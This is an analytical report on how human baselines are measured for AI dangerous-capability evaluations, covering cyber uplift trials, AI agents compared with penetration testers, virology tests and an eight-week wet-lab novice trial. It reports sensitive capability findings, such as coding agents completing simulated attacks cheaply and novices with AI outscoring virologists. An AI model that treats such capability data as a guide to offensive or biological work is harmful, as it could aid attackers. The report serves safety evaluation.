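Claims about novices depend on how much models help people, which tests of models working alone don't show. An uplift study measures this by comparing people with AI help to people without it. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated multi-stage attacks. A randomly chosen half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial ran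 from September 2025 to January 2026.

Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among participants with more technical skill. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the novices' gain in speed.

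These results don't show that the help was negligible. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With groups that small, chance alone could shift the measured difference by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a real improvement.

The models' safeguards also reduced the help participants received. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group had to follow up at least three times. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to hold even with the safeguards removed, so this trial could understate the relevant risk even though it measured people's performance directly.

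RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process hung.

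The trial is still valid evidence that novices and technical people with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours to work usually couldn't complete the harder attacks. But the conclusion that AI didn't put those attacks within a novice's reach was out of date by the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, about a month after the trial ended and more than three months before publication.

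The conclusion may have been too strong even in 2025, because participants used the models as chatbots. An agent that runs commands itself removes much of the work that novices found difficult, and RAND didn't test the 2025 models in that form. The follow-up therefore shows the combined effect of better models and a better way of using them. Its successes also weren't all independent, because one model used progress that another had left on a target system.

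The second study was cheap because RAND already had the human results. Once people have attempted a task under recorded conditions, evaluators can test each new model on it for a few dollars and compare its results with theirs. Evaluators can't reuse results from participants who had AI help this way, because those results depend on the models available at the time. The tasks also have to stay private, because a model that has seen published solutions during training may find a task easy that is still as hard for people. Peters thought this had almost certainly happened with many of the public tasks in the 2025 study.

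### Professionals and agents on a live network

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents directly with professionals, so they didn't need to estimate how long tasks should take. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The university had agreed to the test. The researchers scored each valid finding for its technical complexity and seriousness, and counted only the first ten hours of the longer AI runs.

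The best AI entry combined several models in ARTEMIS, software the researchers built to coordinate many agents at once, and finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The results for a single model, GPT-5, depended heavily on the software that ran it. The table also gives GPT-5's success rate on Cybench where Lin and colleagues report one.

| Software running GPT-5 | Success on Cybench | Score on live network | Professionals it outscored |
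|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex | – | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

A developer that had tested GPT-5 only with CyAgent could have reported that it was weaker than every professional in the study. With ARTEMIS, the same model performed about as well as the middle of the group. The two programs had almost the same success rate on Cybench's competition challenges, so those results didn't predict the difference. More accurate human times for Cybench wouldn't have helped, because the individual challenges don't require the model to organise a long search across many machines, as the live network did.

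Whether an agent is weaker than a professional also depends on which professional it is compared with. The participants' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, and they found between three and 13 valid vulnerabilities each. Beating five of the ten participants is consistent with beating anywhere from about 19% to 81% of similar professionals. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The ten hours were also short, since a typical penetration test lasts one to two weeks, and the professionals might have gained more from extra time than the agents would have.

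The researchers then chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each one at least once. ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but hadn't noticed the opportunities, so its unaided failures would be poor evidence that it couldn't help a person who knew where to look.

Some tasks were easier for the professionals and others were easier for the AI system, ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS struggled to use the interface and missed the flaw without hints. None of the professionals broke into an old server, because their browsers would not open its outdated login page, but ARTEMIS got in by working from the command line. An expert who rated these two tasks by how hard they are for people would have ranked them in the wrong order for the AI.

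## Biology tasks: expert tests and laboratory trials

Evaluators can get human completion times for cyber tasks free from hacking competitions, but there are no public contests in handling dangerous viruses. To measure a human baseline in biology, evaluators have to recruit people and sometimes provide a laboratory. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how many questions experts answer correctly, or how many people finish within a fixed period, rather than how long the work takes.

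### Why biologists are hard to time

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. But few biologists have worked with any particular kind of virus, and a baseline from non-specialists would make the task look harder than it is for an expert.

Laboratory work is also slow. Cells need days to grow, and a researcher may discover only at the end of a procedure that an early step failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI help in a laboratory, which lasted eight weeks. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each. Together they spent about 22,600 hours, nine times as many as METR's baseliners spent on its whole 2025 study. Participants received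 an hourly wage and a completion bonus. Even at an assumed $20 an hour, wages would have come to about $450,000, before the cost of the laboratory, supplies and staff.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also needed a secure laboratory, safety training for every participant and approval from an ethics board. Experts in virology and national security advised on the risks of publishing. For safety, Active Site used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that the products of one could not be used in the next. Because of these precautions, even a full laboratory trial tests participants only on a stand-in for the dangerous work.

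The UK AI Security Institute doesn't publish the details of its high-risk tasks, so outsiders can't attempt them or check whether a difficulty rating is plausible. Publishing the questions can cause problems too. In the study reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the tests early.

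### Expert-level questions that most experts get wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and virology experts wrote and reviewed them. Each question presents 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Zhang and colleagues report that experts who had not seen the questions before had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use anything except AI models and help from colleagues. On average, they got 22.2% right.

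Virologists wrote these questions about work in their field, so without that measurement an evaluator would probably have called them "expert-level", which suggests that a competent expert can answer them. A model that gets 30% right is well ahead of the average expert, but with only that label to go on, its developer could have reported that it failed most expert-level questions, which would have seemed like evidence of inability. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

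The marking rule explains part of the low score. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question entirely right only about 21% of the time. A virologist who scores 22% may therefore know most of the material. An expert who rates a question's difficulty one statement at a time could easily miss this effect and expect colleagues to score much higher than they do.

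The same rule applies to AI models, so it doesn't undermine the comparison with experts. But it means 22% isn't the share of real laboratory problems that virologists can solve. The time limit also matters, because an expert with a whole day might do considerably better. The baseline is enough to test whether a model is weaker than virologists at these questions, but not to place the model on a scale of task lengths.

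Experts' measured scores also show when a developer has set its threshold too high. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warns that some companies' thresholds would now class real virologists as "not concerning enough". Clymer and colleagues' example of a proxy test, which sets the threshold at 50% on questions about bioweapon development, could have this flaw. If the questions were as hard as those in the virology test, a typical expert would fall far below the threshold. PhD holders would also have missed it on the UK AI Security Institute's questions, where they averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

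### Novices who matched the experts on paper

Zhang and colleagues gave 60 of the virology questions to ten people, most of them with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film. The participants alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. They scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts scored 31%. Experts outscored the AI-assisted participants only on a test of general molecular biology, by 33% to 25%.

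The novices' lead over the virologists could partly reflect extra time or chance. They had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. Two participants attempted each question, so if one of each pair used AI, the novices' 27.7% comes from about 60 answers and has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, twice their lead over the experts. The 23-point gain from AI is much too large to be due to chance, although all the answers came from the same ten people, some of whom had experience in writing prompts.

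Safeguards made little difference. Almost 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them, unlike many in RAND's cyber trial. The models often did better alone than the novices with their help, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. A developer would struggle to argue from these results that its model couldn't bring a novice up to an expert's level on written troubleshooting questions.

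### Experts' forecasts for the virology test

The same test provides a check on expert judgement about AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that o3 had already done so by April 2025.

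The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level on the test. The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about when a capability they considered dangerous would arrive.

This was an error about AI progress and not necessarily about the difficulty of the questions. Someone could know exactly how well virologists score and still fail to foresee how quickly models would improve. But developers face the same problem when they estimate how long a safety margin will last. If they ask biologists when a model will reach the threshold, the answer may be wrong by years, even when the threshold comes from measured human performance.

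### Cheaper baselines on a computer

Some biology tasks require only a computer, so they involve no laboratory costs. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) includes three such tasks, which were designing pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and solving a problem related to biosecurity screening. The researchers recruited people with a PhD in biology or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming. Each person had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each task they finished. The researchers analysed results from 9 to 13 people per task.

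The baseline took 175 hours, at about five hours per attempt. The biologists earned roughly $40 an hour, less than half of METR's advertised rate, and their fees came to about $7,000. Three successful baselines on one eight-hour task would cost close to that at METR's rates.

The biologists averaged 33%, 22% and 20%, with partial credit. Every AI model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median biologist on every task for which it gave enough answers to score, and the best models had perfect scores on the DNA design and robot tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices averaged 78% on the DNA design task with AI and 17% without it.

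These baselines probably understate what biologists can do. All three tasks required code, though biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software, and some of the experts' mistakes were programming errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that scores varied widely between individuals, probably because people differed in motivation as well as skill. Liu and colleagues suspect that feedback between tasks would have helped, since some participants might then have spent more time checking their work.

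Low expert scores make a developer's comparison of its model with biologists more cautious, because the model can match the biologists more easily. But the baselines don't show how long the tasks take to complete. The biologists reported using most of the five hours, and many stopped well short of a full solution.

For longer tasks, evaluators have gone back to estimates. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) cites GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genomics and medicine whose authors estimate that each would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. If they are right, one expert attempt at each problem would take 1,290 to 5,160 hours in total, and the upper figure is twice the length of METR's whole 2025 study.

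Koch and colleagues' own benchmark does not use human completion times. AI agents repeat the analyses in 20 published biology studies from the raw data, following the original methods, and the benchmark compares their output with the published results. The best model reproduced 48% of the results closely enough to preserve their main scientific meaning. The published results provide a clear target, but the benchmark does not measure what share of biologists would reach it from the same instructions. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the original papers may contain errors or describe their methods incompletely, so some of the models' failures may be on analyses that nobody could reproduce.

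### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Written and computer-based tests leave out the manual work, where many researchers expect novices to fail. Active Site tested this expectation in a trial that ran from June to August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial came closer than RAND's cyber study to the conditions that an inability claim has to cover.

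The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had equipment and materials but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks.

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

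The AI group did slightly better on less demanding measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people succeeded with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

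The result supports the narrower claim that most novices with the AI models of mid-2025 could not finish these tasks in eight weeks of half days. About one in 20 did finish, and given the size of the group, the true rate could be as high as 13%. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people might try.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. But participants weren't allowed to study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined person could do both.

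### What experts expected from the trial

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each trial group that would complete the core tasks. The table shows their median forecasts, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, alongside the figures Active Site had used to decide how many participants it needed.

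| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Active Site's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the work best. They expected more than four times as many novices to succeed without AI as actually did. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them noisy. But experts who rate difficulty often underestimate how hard their own routine work is for others, and the virologists' error fits that pattern.

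An error like this can hide a harmful effect. Suppose a developer saves money by testing only novices who use AI and asking virologists to estimate how many would succeed without it. If 20% succeed with AI, the developer compares this with the virologists' estimate of 30% and concludes that its model gives no help. But the measured success rate without AI was 6.6%, so the model has roughly tripled it.

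The success rates that Active Site assumed when planning were much more accurate for some tasks than for others. It assumed that 53% of people without AI would succeed at growing cells, close to the actual 55%, although Hong and colleagues say that the success rate was much higher than anticipated. It also assumed that 85.5% of people with AI would succeed at assembling DNA, but only 12 of the 77 (16%) did. Expert consultation and pilot tests had led the planners to expect this to be the easiest core task for people with AI, but it proved far harder than growing cells.

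### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Practical skill seemed to matter a lot in the DNA task. Hong and colleagues found that 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so most of the failures appear to have happened at the laboratory bench.

SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported that many people had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials and four others used an unsuitable method, leaving 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

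The planning stage was pure computer work, where AI should have been most useful, but the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial might find a larger benefit.

Even with better advice, the AI group would probably have fallen short of the original expectations. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group. That is twice the actual rate but well under half of the 85.5% that Active Site had assumed. This estimate may also be too optimistic, because the 29 people who found a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest.

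The reanalysis can't show how much AI would help today. That would take a new trial, because better models might also help with practical problems that the 2025 models handled badly. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected little change in a 2026 repeat, with a median prediction of a 7% success rate with AI. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no success rates.

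### Tacit knowledge as a difficulty rating

Researchers who doubt that AI can turn a novice into a competent virologist often cite tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Zhang and colleagues, citing Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), count it among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. If the skeptics are right, a model can answer every written question correctly and still leave a novice unable to do the work.

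Some of the trial's results support this view. Participants in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from watching than from reading. Participants with AI also rated its help lower in week eight than in week two. However, the researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

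SecureBio's scientists argue that the barrier is lower than critics think. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak objected to treating all laboratory skills as one obstacle. They and their co-authors drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long different skills take to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
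|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition. Many procedures also tolerate mistakes.

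Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not how quickly someone could learn it alone, because students usually have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The estimates in the table are difficulty ratings, and so is the sceptics' view that a novice would need years of training. The two sides' estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of ten or more.

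Active Site's trial comes closest to measuring how long novices take to learn the necessary skills, but it was too short to show this. Its 39 sessions totaled 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Most novices would have failed to finish in that time whether the skills take "weeks to months" to learn or years. Because more than 90% of participants didn't finish, the trial can't provide even a rough estimate of the typical time to completion.

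The trial also had no comparison group of trained biologists, so we don't know how many experienced people would have completed the tasks in 156 hours without instructions, or therefore how much of the novices' failure came from inexperience. The virologists' forecasts suggest that people in the field would overestimate how many experienced people would succeed.

Written tests can't fill the gap, although SecureBio calls the Virology Capabilities Test its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". A written question can cover only know-how that someone has put into words. Jia and colleagues themselves distinguish this from bodily skills such as steady pipetting, which the test doesn't measure. A developer that counts on novices lacking those skills to prevent harm is relying on an estimate that could be wrong by months or years.

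## Cheaper substitutes for timing every task

Laboratory trials are hard to shorten, but evaluators whose tasks run on a computer can avoid timing people on every task. They can infer a task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, or ask AI models to rate how difficult it is. They can also time people on a random sample of the tasks and use the results to correct the experts' ratings of the rest.

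### Inferring human times from models' results

Exam boards can use statistical methods called item response theory to estimate both how hard each question is and how strong each candidate is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question that only the strongest candidates answer correctly is probably hard. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) treats AI models as the candidates and uses their results to predict how long tasks would take people.

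The researchers start with a record of which models succeeded at which tasks, covering METR's original suite and four other benchmarks. They then fit the equation

p = σ(a(θ − b))

where p is a model's chance of success, θ is its ability and b is the task's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model has even odds when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The fit estimates all these numbers at once, but the difficulties have no units, because adding the same amount to every θ and b changes nothing.

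To convert difficulty into minutes, the researchers use METR's human times. They fit a straight line through METR's tasks:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithms of the times (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. A task three units harder than another should therefore take a person about 11.5 times as long. The researchers then apply the line to benchmarks without measured times.

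The line can have an R² of 0.81 and still miss individual tasks by a lot, because METR's tasks vary so widely in length. If their times were spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, the line's prediction for a single task would typically be off by a factor of about four. METR's own estimates are typically off by a factor of about three. The line also partly predicts estimates rather than measured times, since METR had only estimated the length of most of its longest tasks.

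Annotators had sorted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified into four time categories, so the methods can be tested on those tasks too. The table shows how often each method's category matched the annotators'.

| Method | Problems in the annotators' category |
|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 41.6% |
| Share of models that solve the problem | 38.6% |
| Estimate by Gemini 3 Pro | 36.0% |
| Estimate by GPT-5.2 | 6.6% |
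| Always choosing "15 minutes to an hour" | 52.2% |

BRIDGE did best of the methods that Liu, Gala and colleagues tested, and its estimates rose from each category to the next. But always choosing the most common category would have been right more often than BRIDGE was.

The annotators' categories are also ratings, so a mismatch doesn't prove that BRIDGE was wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that some problems marked as under 15 minutes took more than an hour. But BRIDGE's estimates centre on four to 15 minutes, while the annotators put 306 of the 500 problems at 15 minutes or more. If the annotators' times were too short, BRIDGE's were probably even further below the true times.

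One possible reason is that BRIDGE measures how hard a task is for AI, then expresses that difficulty as the time a person would need. If models have trained on many similar problems, they will solve the task often, and BRIDGE will underestimate how long it takes a person. Lenient scoring has the same effect. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, the researchers used an AI judge that had no expert answers to compare with the models' work.

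BRIDGE is better suited to measuring progress, which a constant error doesn't distort. It gives a doubling time of about six months for the best models' time horizons, close to METR's estimate of seven. When Liu, Gala and colleagues randomly removed 70% of the results and repeated the fit, the new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. This shows that the method doesn't need every model to attempt every task, but it doesn't show that the time estimates are accurate.

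### Tasks that no model solves

BRIDGE has a more basic limitation for inability claims. Liu, Gala and colleagues left out every Cybench challenge that no model solved, because item response theory can't reliably estimate the difficulty of such tasks. An inability claim about the strongest models depends on those tasks.

The equation shows why. If every model fails a task, the fit keeps improving as b increases, so the results set a minimum for the task's difficulty but no maximum. Suppose the best model has a two-hour time horizon, the capability threshold is 20 hours of skilled work, and an unsolved task has a discrimination of 1.8, the average for SWE-bench. The model should fail about 97% of the time if the task would take a person ten hours, which is below the threshold, and 99.9% of the time if it would take 52 hours, which is above it.

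Researchers can't tell from a few failed attempts whether the task takes ten hours or 52. Failing a ten-hour task is evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a model above the threshold could also fail a 52-hour task. The software could still produce a figure for the task, but that figure would come mostly from the researchers' assumptions.

A task's difficulty becomes measurable once a stronger model solves it. BRIDGE could therefore support a claim about a small or older model that fails tasks other models pass, but not about the most capable model.

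BRIDGE looks accurate on the Cybench challenges that at least one model solved. Of its estimates for the 13 challenges compared, 12 fell within a factor of two of the first-solve time. But the researchers had fitted their line to the times of METR's baseliners, not those of competition winners. If the winning teams were several times faster than a typical professional, BRIDGE's estimates are several times too short for the professionals they were supposed to represent.

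The Cybench results also came from only nine models, and only one of them, GPT-4o, had attempted METR's tasks. The other eight can be linked to METR's human times only through other benchmarks. A developer with a private set of dangerous-capability tasks would have to run a range of models on them and would face the same problem.

### AI models as raters

Asking an AI model for a time estimate is simpler and can also be done for unsolved tasks. In the SWE-bench comparison, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 received each problem's description and some example times. GPT-5.2 scored 6.6%, less than the 8.4% it would have scored by putting all 500 problems in the one-to-four-hour category, so it probably overestimated the times for most of them. On Cybench, both models overestimated the first-solve times but ranked the tasks in roughly the right order.

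Overestimating a proxy task's difficulty is the safer mistake, but a developer can't rely on estimates to err in that direction. The two models' estimates also covered too narrow a range. An estimator that gives similar times to short and long tasks will underestimate some of the longest, even if its estimates are too high on average.

AI estimates look better in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). An AI judge read records of work that people had done with coding agents and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of those by METR's staff, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic had reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude on software tickets, compared with 0.67 for human estimators.

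These figures measure different things, because Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with tracked working time, whereas METR compared the judge's with 34 human estimates. If people and the judge underestimate the same tasks, their estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. The judge could also read a full record of the work, which an evaluator doesn't have for a task that nobody has completed.

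#### What AI panels estimated

A panel of AI models might seem to solve the problem of relying on one rater. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning and revise their figures. The researchers gave five copies of an AI model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer.

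On three cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 panels estimated the success rate of one AI agent after seeing the success rates of the others, rather than rating tasks. Their estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average.

The panels relied heavily on knowing which models were strong. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym became negative. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is the situation a developer faces with a new frontier model.

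The researchers also repeated a 2025 survey by Murray and colleagues. The survey asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a given Cybench challenge was the hardest an AI model could solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed at developing malware with that model's help. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group of human experts by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from the same group by 12.8 points. That group differed from a second group of human experts by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel was at least 11.6 points away from the second group. Nobody knows which human group was more accurate.

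One challenge in that survey shows how errors in difficulty data can spread to risk estimates. The human experts noted that the challenge's first-solve time was too long for its technical difficulty, and they put the attacker's chance of success at 30 to 39%. The AI panels put it at 51 to 61%, perhaps because they treated the time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

Five copies of one model also don't provide five independent opinions. In a survey about ransomware, four of the five members of each AI panel misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Changing the model behind a panellist moved its first estimate by 4.8 points on average, compared with 2.4 for changing the panellist's role. A developer who uses AI raters should therefore compare different models, but would still need to time people on the tasks to find an error that all the models share.

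### Timing a random sample

An evaluator can measure the experts' shared error without timing people on every task. Experts rate the whole set, and the evaluator then picks some tasks at random and times people on them. For each timed task, the evaluator calculates

d = log(measured time / rated time)

The average of d measures the rating bias, and its spread reflects the scatter. With n timed tasks and a standard deviation of s, the 95% range for the average is

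average of d ± t × s/√n

where t is about 2.26 for ten tasks and 2.02 for 40.

Suppose ten timed tasks take twice as long as rated, on average, with a threefold standard deviation. On the logarithmic scale, the average is log 2 and s is log 3. The range for the bias is 0.9 to 4.4, so the ratings could be slightly too high or more than four times too low. With 40 tasks and the same average and standard deviation, the range narrows to 1.4 to 2.8.

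Timing ten tasks can be enough when the safety margin is large. If the ratings imply a 120-fold margin and the time set for the threshold is right, dividing by 4.4 still leaves a 27-fold margin. A fourfold margin would shrink to 0.9, so the model might already have passed the threshold. Even with 40 timed tasks, it could be as small as 1.4.

Timing many tasks once is better than timing a few tasks repeatedly. METR's figures for the scatter in estimates and baselines imply that three successful attempts at each of ten tasks would measure the bias to within a factor of about 2.3, while one successful attempt at each of 30 tasks would measure it to within a factor of about 1.6. Repeated attempts make each task's time more accurate, but the evaluator needs to know the bias across the whole set of ratings.

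METR has used small samples to set task times before. For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Thomas Kwa attempted 28 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and got 24 right. Kwa used the results to assign typical times to the benchmark's five difficulty levels. This took little effort, but the times reflect one person's speed.

The sample also has to stay random when people fail, because replacing a task that nobody finishes with an easier one will make the measured bias too small. METR adjusted some of its MATH and computer-use times by estimating how long people would spend in total before one of them succeeded. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, so METR lengthened the times by 38%. This adjustment doesn't help with a task that everyone fails, but the evaluator should still report the task and the time people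 spent on it.

### Carrying a correction from short tasks to long ones

The available evidence suggests that experts misjudge short and long tasks by different factors, so timing people on the short tasks probably won't give evaluators a correction that works for the long ones.

Annotators underrated the difficulty of SWE-bench's shortest problems by a factor of 8.4 but rated the one-to-four-hour problems about right. Applying the same correction to the longer problems would have made them seem much harder than they are. This error is cautious because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

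Other comparisons show the opposite. The APEX-Agents tasks took about 0.8 times as long as estimated, but the much longer FrontierFinance spreadsheets took about 1.5 times as long. An evaluator who applied the APEX-Agents correction to FrontierFinance would have underestimated how long the spreadsheets took by a factor of 1.9. The two benchmarks had different raters and covered different work, so task length may not explain the difference, but a developer's short and long tasks often differ in those ways too.

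An evaluator can let the correction vary with task length by fitting a line to d against the logarithm of the rated time. The line must extend to the longest tasks. The table shows how uncertain the correction would be for a task rated at 16 hours, assuming threefold scatter and ratings spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Timed tasks | Work for one attempt at each, if the ratings are right | 95% uncertainty at 16 hours |
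|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks rated at 15 minutes to 2 hours | 9 hours | 47-fold either way |
| 40 tasks rated at 15 minutes to 2 hours | 34 hours | 6-fold either way |
| 10 tasks rated at 15 minutes to 16 hours | 43 hours | 4.4-fold either way |

If the sample contains only short tasks, the correction for long ones is close to a guess. Ten tasks that include some long ones give a better estimate than 40 short ones, for only slightly more work. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore spend much of it on a few tasks near the length the safety claim depends on.

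METR's suite shows how difficult that is. Some of its tasks have no measured times because too few people succeeded at them. The timed tasks are therefore not a random selection, so they are a poor guide to the errors in the other tasks' ratings.

### Tasks that are harder for AI than for people

Even perfectly accurate human times would be incomplete evidence, because how hard a task is for people only partly predicts how hard it is for AI. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 computer tasks, such as submitting an expense claim using receipts spread across several applications. It compared the agents' scores with estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person.

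Tasks that took people longer were usually harder for the agents. The agents scored below 30% on 76% of the tasks that would take a person over two hours. But they also scored below 30% on 44% of the tasks that would take under half an hour, and above 70% on only 11% of those. The short group may contain as few as nine tasks, so its exact percentages mean little.

Some of the short tasks depend on abilities that people take for granted. In one, a pop-up window keeps moving across the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

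Failures like this can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a developer's threshold is eight hours of skilled work, and its model fails a 20-minute task because of a moving pop-up. Even if the human time was measured correctly, the developer would calculate a 24-fold safety margin. But the model may be able to do hours of the dangerous work if that work consists of writing code and running commands.

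The choice of proxy tasks can therefore matter more than the accuracy of their times. METR estimated that in early 2025, models' time horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. More than 75% of the failures examined in the original OSWorld study involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A developer who tested only visual computer use could have reported a margin dozens of times larger than a developer who tested software tasks.

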